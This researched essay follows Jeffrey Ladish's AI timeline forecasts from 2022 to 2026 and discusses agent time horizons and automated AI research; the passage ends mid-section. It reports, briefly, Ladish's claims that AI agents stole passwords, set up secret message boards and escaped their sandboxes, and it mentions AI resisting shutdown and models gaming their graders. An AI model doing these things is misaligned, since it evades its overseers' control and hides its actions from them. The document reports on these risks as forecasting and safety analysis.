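# Jeffrey Ladish on AI timelines and the pace of capability growth

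## Who Jeffrey Ladish is and what he has said about when

Jeffrey Ladish is a computer security specialist who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and deception and explains the results to policymakers and the public. Before starting Palisade, he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, through his consulting firm, Gordian, according to the Foresight Institute's *AI Threat Models, Hacking, Deception, and Manipulation*. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he recalled a time when he and Ben Mann were the whole security team, both working part time. He left in 2022, so his first-hand experience of a leading AI company dates from before ChatGPT became widely known. Much of what he has since said about the mood inside such companies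 comes from friends who work there.

An AI timeline is a person's expectation of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level matters as much as the year, since two people who both say "five years" may be thinking of quite different levels. Ladish often talks about human-level AI, by which he means AI that can do everything a human can do, including long-term planning, hacking and deception. Superhuman AI is better than the best humans, either in one domain or in all of them. The program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman at chess but can do nothing else.

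An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on a computer. Ladish compares it to a remote worker who sends emails, joins video calls and supervises other people. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Ladish came to the subject of AI timelines through model weights. If securing them takes years, it matters a great deal how many years remain before a government would find them worth stealing.

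### From 2022 to the February 2024 talk

Ladish traces his change of mind about AI to an exchange with an early version of Claude, which he described to Gus Docker in early 2025 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control*. He was working at Anthropic at the time, and ChatGPT had not yet been released. OpenAI's older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had impressed him, but he wasn't sure how smart they were. When a skin infection made his arm swell, he asked Claude whether he should go to the emergency room. Claude listed the warning signs, and he had all of them. He went straight to urgent care, where he was told he needed antibiotics immediately. He concluded that "scaling works", meaning that training the same fairly simple kind of model with more data and computing power produces intelligence.

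This is a recollection from 2025, not a forecast made in 2022, and people who describe a change of mind afterward tend to make it neater than it was. One good medical answer is also weak evidence for a general claim about scaling. By his own account, Ladish was persuaded mainly by the gap between Claude and the two models he had seen before it.

His writing from the time was more reserved about dates. In 2022 he and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, wrote a forum post on the big problems that information security might help solve. Without naming a year, they said they expected governments to try to steal from the developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability, and they wanted those developers to build up their defences early.

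The February 2024 talk comes closer to one, though indirectly. Ladish was speaking about the theft of model weights at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. RAND, an American research institute, had set out five levels of security, the fifth being strong enough to hold off determined attacks by the most capable state hackers. Ladish guessed that most AI companies were somewhere between the second and third levels. RAND had suggested in an interim report that some of the research needed for the fifth might take as long as five years. "Five years seems like a lot of time to me," Ladish told the audience, adding that he did not know how they felt about timelines but would prefer a much lower number. He thought the models of the day were not yet dangerous enough for a theft to be a catastrophe, but he expected that to change "in not too many years".

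He also passed on an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems might be two to three years from a biological weapons capability. Ladish neither endorsed nor disputed the estimate.

We can infer a little about Ladish's own timeline from this. He would have had no reason to find a five-year research programme awkward if he thought dangerous models were twenty years off, so he evidently saw a fair chance of their arriving within those five years or soon after. But the talk was about security, and he put no date on AGI.

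### "Maybe it's ten years or maybe it's two"

Two months later, in April 2024, he did give numbers when Daniel Filan interviewed him for *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of Filan's AI safety research podcast, AXRP. Filan asked how society should work out when AI developers have to start doing things differently. Ladish answered that a government ought to forecast how far off the most general capabilities are, expect large uncertainty, and act on the forecast anyway. He thought there was a substantial possibility that AGI was not far away, but said nobody knew: "maybe it's ten years or maybe it's two."

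He attached a probability to it only in the next sentence, where he said that with that much uncertainty, if you think there is a 10% chance that it's two years, drastic action is more than justified. He presented the 10% as something "you" might think. It is probably close to his own estimate, since he had just been describing what a government would do if it believed what he believed, but he didn't say so. Even if the figure is his, it doesn't establish his best guess, which could be four years or nine.

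Ladish's argument depends little on his best guess about timing. If the harm would be irreversible, even a modest chance of its coming soon is enough to act on. In his view, AI systems that can do research on their own mark a point of no return, after which people would be unlikely to stay in control. He wanted the leading developers to work in very secure environments and report closely on what they were doing, more like a nuclear weapons project than a tech company. Someone can accept his 10% and still disagree, by doubting that the harm is irreversible or by giving more weight to the drawbacks of the restrictions. Ladish knew that some people disagreed, and he proposed bringing the best experts together to decide where the red lines should go. He wanted to include Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of the larger risks, though Ladish admitted that he does not like him. He said he would argue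 there that the time to do things differently had already come.

He was much more exact about what AI systems could do in April 2024. Skilled users could get language models to write very good phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. His working hypothesis, which Palisade was still testing, was that the models were about as good as a decent human at writing a single one. Models could also produce the fake website or malicious code behind the email, but did so badly without human help. Palisade had built a system that hired people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. It got one worker to fill balloons and bring them to an address, and another to buy congratulations cards. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could fill in forms on most websites using a browser extension. Ladish was fairly sure that its predecessor,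 GPT-3.5, would be far worse at this, though he had not checked. He said that the systems of the day obviously could not seize power.

From there he looked ahead in two ways. The first was a rule of thumb about scaffolding, the hand-written software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it on track. He thought a later model might do with very little scaffolding what a 2024 model could do with a lot. Palisade's TaskRabbit system needed plenty of special code, but a future model might need only an instruction to hire somebody. He didn't say when this would happen.

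Ladish wanted to see whether an AI system could deceive a person by voice in real time. He said response delays made this hard and his team might not manage it in the next few months, but "I bet in a year we could totally do it." For AGI, he gave a range of two to ten years. His forecasts are more precise for smaller milestones closer to his own work, as one would hope from a careful forecaster, but that precision is little evidence of his accuracy on AGI.

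### "Very close"

By early 2025 Ladish's tone had changed. When Docker opened by asking what situation the world was in, he replied that we are "very close" to AI systems that can do everything a human can do. He included hacking, deception, and long-term planning and execution, which he calls strategic capabilities. He also said we are "very close" to systems that nobody will be able to control. Later in the conversation, which a second podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, reposted as *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, he said that humanity was on track to build AI smarter than itself "very soon". He did not give a year for any of these statements.

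Ladish did give a timeframe when he discussed AI agents. Docker had described friends and family who think of AI as a chatbot they can stop whenever they like. Ladish wanted such people, when they think "one or two years in the future", to picture AI as a coworker they email instead. The coworker asks for a couple of hours, does two days of work in that time and comes back with a whole report. Along the way it writes to other people, some of whom may be agents too.

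This is nearly a forecast, but Ladish offered it as something to imagine and gave no odds. He had first explained that AI companies were openly trying to build such agents and stood to make a great deal of money from them. The milestone is also lower than human-level AI, because a colleague who can complete a two-day assignment need not be able to plan over years or outwit an intelligence service. He said that nobody could yet ask an AI programmer for a complete email application and have it build the whole thing. He said "very close" because he expected the remaining gap to close quickly, though he did not think it was small. He based this on new ways of training models and on what his friends in the industry expected of automated research.

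Late in the conversation, Docker said he sensed a belief that very advanced systems would arrive "basically within years", and asked why. Ladish didn't dispute the phrase or give a narrower estimate. He said the future of technology is hard to predict and that he "can't claim to know for sure." He told people who had tried the best models and still found them unimpressive that he might be wrong. He said he would be very happy if some of these things were 10 or 20 years away, but he did not want to plan on it, "because that's not what it looks like to me."

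He was again careful not to make his policy advice depend on the date. If superhuman hacking systems are a long way off, as sceptics believe, a promise not to build them gives up nothing, because nobody could build them anyway. If they are near, the promise is prudent. But a ban needs a definition and someone to enforce it, and a ban broad enough to catch a dangerous hacking system early may well block useful security tools years before the danger arrives. The ban could therefore do some harm even if the sceptics are right. Ladish would presumably reply that this is a small loss to accept for protection, but that reply depends on how soon the danger arrives.

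In the same interview he gave tighter estimates, of one, two or three years, for AI hacking and self-replication. Those estimates belong with his work at Palisade and are separate from the general milestones here.

### The 2026 interviews

His later appearances focus more on what AI systems are already doing. In May 2026 he talked for about two hours with Nathan Labenz, the host who had reposted the Docker interview. The episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, covers self-replication, AI systems that resist shutdown, and what its chapter list calls rogue AI ecology.

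On September 17, 2026, Ladish appeared on the live show of TMZ, an entertainment news site. TMZ's write-up, *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026), reports him saying that people inside AI companies are seriously frightened, and comparing AI agents to the film's velociraptors as they work out how to get round the fences. He said thousands of agents had already broken into internal systems and taken hundreds of passwords. He also said some had set up secret message boards, given themselves names and a hierarchy, and worked together to escape their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run them. His only remarks about the future were that AI hacking could eventually reach cars, planes and banks, and that the companies were still working towards systems that can build even smarter AI. He gave no year for either. The article is a short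 paraphrase and names no company or incident that a reader could look up, so it is better evidence of what Ladish was telling a mass audience than of the break-ins.

Fox News followed on October 3 with *Former Anthropic security leader warns AI agents are becoming too autonomous* (Cirrone, 2026). The article reported Ladish's view, again about the present, that humanity has no real strategies for keeping autonomous agents under control, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic grow more capable of hacking and deception.

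| Date | Source | Milestone | Timing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as told in early 2025 | Future of Life Institute | None; more data and computing power yield intelligence | None | A conviction, as he remembers it |
| February 2024 | Ladish | Models so dangerous that theft would be a catastrophe | "In not too many years" | "I think" |
| April 2024 | AXRP | AGI | Perhaps two years, perhaps ten | "We don't know"; 10% for two years, put as an "if" |
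| April 2024 | AXRP | AI that deceives a person by voice in real time | Within a year | "I bet" |
| Early 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | Human-level AI | "Very close" | Flat at first, then "can't claim to know for sure" |
| Early 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | Agents that work like a remote colleague | One or two years | A picture for listeners, without odds |
| September 2026 | TMZ | AI that builds smarter AI | None | Companies are working towards it |
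| October 2026 | Cirrone | Control of autonomous agents | The present | Flat: no real strategies exist |

### What shifted

Ladish's date for AGI is the hardest thing to track. The range of two to ten years he gave in April 2024 began in April 2026 and ends in 2034. He neither repeated that range to Docker nor withdrew it. In early 2025 he said "one or two years", which means early 2027 at the latest, but he was talking about agents, so the remark doesn't show that his date for AGI had moved closer.

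His confidence changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, he mentioned ten years together with one other possibility. In 2025, he said he would love to hear that it would take ten years, but he didn't expect it. The questions may explain part of the change. Filan asked how a government should act when it doesn't know, which invites a wide range, whereas Docker simply asked where things stood. But the questions probably don't explain all of it, because between the two conversations OpenAI released a new kind of model, trained to solve problems by trial and error, and Ladish cited it as a reason to think capable agents were near.

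Ladish's milestone also changed, from AGI to AI that can do everything a human can, though the two are close enough that he may have meant the same thing by both. On television and in the press in 2026, he emphasized agents that were already misbehaving. He didn't need a timeline to warn about current behavior, and a short segment on a celebrity news show is a poor place to give one.

Ladish did not give a best-guess year for human-level AI in either the 2024 or the 2025 interview, or a probability that it would arrive by any particular date. He also did not describe a way to test whether it had arrived. "Everything a human can do" is a demanding standard with no obvious threshold, and a system could meet most of it for years while people argued about the rest. The voice deception bet and the remote colleague are easier to check, since each describes something a person could watch an AI system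 do.

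## Why he expects capable agents soon

Ladish gave his fullest reasons in the early 2025 conversation with Docker that The Cognitive Revolution reposted. He argued that models that learn from text know a great deal but have hardly practised doing anything. A new training method gives them that practice, and he saw no reason why it should be limited to short tasks. He also expected skill in code and mathematics to spread to other work. He offered no calculation, and based his case on a few striking results, some comparisons with how people learn, and what friends at the AI companies told him.

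### Reading without practice

Imitation learning means training a model to predict human-written text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns facts and general patterns, such as how a proof proceeds. Ladish compared the result to someone who has read every textbook in the world but never tried to do anything. Such a model answers questions well but gets lost when asked to carry out a series of operations on a spreadsheet.

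He noticed a weakness in the comparison himself. A person who had only read programming books would write code that doesn't run, but these models could already write some code that worked. The internet also has many records of people doing things, such as forum threads where programmers fix a bug together, so imitation teaches some practical skill. GPT-4 had also learned from more than text, because OpenAI had rewarded it for answers that people rated highly. So the difference between reading and doing is one of degree. That difference still fits what users saw in 2024, when models could explain far more than they could carry out.

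### Learning by trial and error

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error learning, to train o1, its first reasoning model. The company gave the model mathematics and programming problems, had it write out a long series of steps, and rewarded it when the final answer was right. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon described its own method. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model purely by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to copy. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, by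 alternating trial and error with rounds of imitating examples.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each success a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. It then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those scores. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

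### The figures he quoted from memory

As evidence that this works fast, Ladish cited results from Codeforces, a website that ranks programmers by their performance in timed contests. Palisade uses it to screen engineers. He said DeepSeek-V3, which he described as trained just by imitation, was better than 11% of competitors, and R1, which was built from V3, was better than 94 or 96%.

The first figure is wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts V3 at 58.7% and R1 at 96.3%. The 11% is the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o, as El-Kishky and colleagues (2025) reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. That paper also confirms the 99.8% that Ladish gave for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1.

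The corrected jump, from 1,134 to 2,029 on the Codeforces rating scale, is smaller but still very large. Codeforces estimates one contestant's chance of finishing ahead of another as 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. With a difference of 895, R1 would finish ahead of V3 about 99 times in 100. DeepSeek had also already trained V3 on solutions written by an earlier model of the R1 type, so V3 was not a clean example of imitation from human text. OpenAI's models are better evidence for Ladish's point than DeepSeek's. GPT-4o was at 11%, o1 at 89% and o3 at 99.8%, and OpenAI announced all three in 2024.

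His other example was AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games purely by playing against itself. Ladish said the researchers went away for "a long lunch, four hours" and came back to find it superhuman at Go, but the four-hour figure is for chess. Silver and colleagues (2018) reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In Go, it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to do four hours of that work.

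A figure of thirty hours would support Ladish's point almost as well. The bigger difficulty is that Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one. Most work doesn't allow this kind of practice, and Ladish granted that progress in the real world would take longer. His claim that practice can quickly improve a model beyond what it learned by imitation still holds after both corrections, at least for problems that a computer can mark.

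### Why long tasks are harder

Docker asked why Palisade or OpenAI couldn't hire an AI as a programmer if models did so well in programming contests. Ladish answered that real jobs take many more steps than contest problems, and that it is hard to tell which early step caused a late success. Specialists call this the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose an agent builds a web application in 50 steps and is scored only at the end, on whether the application works. The application crashes because the agent chose a poor way to store the data at step 7 and skipped a check at step 13. The whole attempt gets a reward of zero, so the training program marks down all 50 steps, including the 48 that were fine. With enough attempts, the good choices would stand out from the bad ones, but each attempt may take hours.

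Success also becomes rare. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts. A batch of eight attempts will then nearly always contain no successes, and the model learns nothing from it. At 99% per step, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their odds are better than these, but the calculation shows why a small gain in reliability can make a much longer task possible.

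Ladish expected the companies to have people divide long tasks into smaller ones and grade each part, and later to have AI systems do both. He thought this would take more data, computing power and engineering, and saw no fundamental barrier. But grading requires knowing which intermediate steps are good, which is much of the original problem, and a model can learn to get good grades without doing the job.

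He also pointed to generals and business leaders, who run projects that last decades, though none of them could first practise on a series of such projects. They learned on tasks of weeks or months and generalized. The comparison leaves out the important fact that a general keeps learning during the campaign.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, based his case for longer timelines on AI's inability to learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he argued that people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. Language models don't learn this way because their weights stay fixed while they work. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a single mistake and giving the next student written notes. Patel gave even odds that by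 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, for any white-collar work. He also doubted that agents would soon be reliable at general computer work, partly because a model training on a two-hour task has to work for two hours before each reward.

Patel's objection seems stronger than any Docker raised with Ladish, but it doesn't show that agents need human-style learning for every long job. An agent can keep notes, reread them and run tests, which may be enough for some work.

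### What METR measured

Ladish cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on how well models handled long tasks in early 2025. He said that they beat people on research tasks of one to four hours but were still worse at tasks that would take an engineer days. He was probably referring to *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues. *RE-Bench* compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The study supports Ladish less directly than he implied, because it gave more time for the same problems and found that people used the extra time better; it did not test longer tasks.

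In March 2025 METR introduced a more direct measure, the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the task took them. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than people do.

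Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes that August. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. She had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours near the top of her range. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

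That is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, found the same rate, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. But progress was steadier than some had feared. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a big expansion of this training might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The expansion came but produced no very large jumps.

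METR's estimates for individual models are uncertain. Its range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because it had few tasks long enough to test the model. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly all the growth since Ladish spoke has been in the harder range, so it is more impressive than the chart suggests.

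METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Its human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee may need much less time for a 40-hour task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from requests that no agent could fulfil, an objection Naam addresses. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also suggests that agents can handle only shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At a success rate of roughly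 50%, they could therefore do tasks that take a researcher about three hours, compared with a week on METR's tests.

Ladish was right that the trend mattered more than the weakness of models in early 2025. How far models have come depends heavily on whether the work has a clear test of success.

### From code to other work

Ladish gave the least support for his expectation that progress in code and mathematics would extend to everything else. He noted that training GPT-4 on code had also improved its analysis of text, and that people carry lessons from one field to another. He conceded that o1 and R1 were not yet showing much of this transfer, but expected it to come as training improved. R1's results fit that concession, since the model did better than 96% of human contestants on Codeforces but still trailed experts with doctorates and web access on a set of difficult science questions.

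Evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are hard to check. METR's November 2026 update included some of those tasks, such as designing new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

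Improvement of that kind does not prove that skill carries over, because companies can also train models directly on writing, planning and research, with people or other models as graders. Outsiders would see much the same result either way. The difference matters for forecasting when agents will arrive mainly because direct training needs new data and graders for each kind of work, while carry-over would need almost none.

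Ladish also argued that agents superhuman only at hacking, coding and financial trading would already be extremely dangerous, however bad they were at persuasion. He added that they might design successors that learn human skills faster. This gives a reason to worry even if skills in those areas don't carry over to others, but it also means that such agents could fall well short of human-level AI.

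### Frightened friends and the charge of hype

Docker asked Ladish what he would say to people who suspect that AI companies predict amazing advances to attract funding. Ladish thought it fair to distrust the chief executives. He based his own view on talking over beers with researchers, some of them on safety teams, who said they were scared and kept hoping progress would stop. He said they had no such incentive to exaggerate, and that people at Redwood Research, a research group outside the companies, were telling him the same. He also urged sceptics to look for themselves by reading R1's reasoning or having a model write them a small game.

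A worried engineer talking to a friend has less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive raising money. But many employees own shares in their companies, and most took the job because they already believed that AI would matter enormously. Ladish's friends are also a selected group, because someone who runs an organisation that warns about loss of control will know many people who share the worry. Those people talk to one another, so ten of them agreeing counts for much less than ten independent opinions. The same problem applies to Redwood, which also works on the risks of AI.

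The researchers' fear is therefore weak evidence about dates. They also reported that new methods kept working and that they saw no barrier to further progress. That report is better evidence, because researchers inside a company see results months before anyone else, and it has held up well so far.

A panel from outside that circle expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, said 2047. This is a severe standard, because falling short in a single occupation would delay the date. It is far above the remote worker Ladish described, though fairly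 close to his "everything a human can do". The panel answered in April and May, before METR's work-week result, and Cotra's experience shows that even a well-informed forecaster can underestimate the pace of progress. Even so, a few months of news can hardly explain a gap of two decades. Many informed people evidently expect AI to take a long time to master the last and messiest parts of human work.

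### The remote worker in 2026

By mid-2026, agents were doing software jobs at least as large as the complete email application that was beyond them when Ladish spoke to Docker. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. A person translating 500 lines every working day would need more than four years. Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, but the job was much larger than the two-day assignment in Ladish's picture of a remote colleague.

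Rewriting a program is also an unusually good task for an agent, because the old program defines what the new one should do and tests can show whether it does. The report that Ladish's imagined colleague brings back can't be checked against anything similar.

Epoch AI tested agents on that less certain kind of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newer models still did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

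## Automated AI research as a cause of acceleration

Ladish thinks automating AI research would affect the pace of progress more than automating any other job. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. In the Docker interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, he said that friends at the leading companies thought this was not far off. He said that only a few hundred people at each company really advance the frontier, and that once AI can do the same research, those few hundred become "many thousands to possibly millions". He suggested that progress would then be even faster than it is now.

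The numbers grow so much because software is easy to copy. Each human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Ladish made this point about AI hackers, and it applies equally to researchers. The copies would also work quickly. Ladish noted that even in early 2025, Claude could read a book in a minute or two.

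Ladish suggests that AI that is superhuman only at technical work could design successors that learn human skills faster. This is plausible for skills that a computer can test. Learning persuasion requires feedback from people, and automating the research doesn't make them respond faster, although a good AI researcher might find a way to learn from fewer people.

Ladish was less accurate in thinking that once AI could build a whole email application, each company would have tens of thousands of AI research engineers and the planet might look very different. Agents can now do jobs of that size, but people still direct the research. Ladish had expected the two abilities to arrive together, but building a program to a known description has turned out to be much easier for AI than doing a research engineer's work.

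### Help, replacement and runaway progress

People often conflate three claims about automated AI research. One is that AI helps researchers, for instance by writing their code while they decide what to try. A stronger claim is that AI can replace them, so that a company would lose nothing by doing without them. The strongest is that replacement leads to runaway progress, with each generation of AI building a better one in less time than the last. That idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

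Ladish specified fully automated research, so he was talking about AI replacing human researchers. He predicted that this would make progress much faster. He did not say that progress would keep accelerating, though his remark about AI designing its successors suggests it.

Faster progress doesn't show that AI has replaced human researchers. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Even if AI did replace researchers, that wouldn't guarantee runaway progress, because research depends on more than the number of researchers.

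### What more researchers would add

The following example is not Ladish's. A project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 thinking, coding and reading results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the labour ten times faster, the 60 days become six and the project takes 46 days, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even with unlimited labour, the 40 days of waiting would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

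Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied similar reasoning to coding. If the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The 40-day wait in the example could be shorter. Good researchers can learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, stop a failing one early or run several at once. But running several at once takes more chips, and automated researchers also run on chips, so a million copies would compete with their own experiments for the same machines.

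In 2025, Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, argued for longer timelines largely on the grounds that computing power is limited. He argued that thinking and experiments are complements, so a large increase in one helps little without more of the other. AI companies have always expanded both together, so their history doesn't show what would happen if thinking multiplied and experiments did not.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses a less restrictive model, in which labour and experiments are equally important and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the speed, and going from 300 researchers to a million gives about 58 times, with no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about Ladish's argument is over which model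 is more accurate. Cotra also warns against equating speed with numbers, since ten people get much less done than one person who works ten times as fast. Ladish's "millions" therefore overstates the gain if it means only more researchers, though AI that also thinks faster would make up some of the difference.

Research judgement is a separate difficulty, because quick coding doesn't help much with deciding which experiments are worth running. One contributor to the discussion of Kwa's post described testing many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. More testing still has value, but it may fill the queue for chips with mediocre ideas.

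Research also has diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows down even with AI doing all the research.

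### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worked through these steps in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained it to Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. About a year later, it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

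Lifland's reply to the bottlenecks is that the AI systems start that year as fast programmers but become more capable during it. Each gain makes them better at research, which leads to further gains. An AI with better judgement than any human would choose better experiments and so get more out of the same chips. This is a good answer to the worked example, which changed only the speed of labour, not its quality. It doesn't settle the question of diminishing returns, because the AI systems' judgement might still improve more slowly than the problems get harder.

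The authors did not all expect superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland says the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that it had moved later by the time they published. The authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

When Ladish spoke to Docker, the public had little evidence on this from inside the companies. The most important evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

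METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

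Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on Erdil's objection. Outsiders can't check this finding because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential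 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

This is strong evidence that AI helps researchers a great deal. It is also evidence that AI had not already replaced them, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers did describe "signs of life".

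### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Her calculation uses effective compute, which combines the gains from bigger training runs and better methods. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how many times more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one if the developer had kept the older methods. If a developer doubles the computing power and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold.

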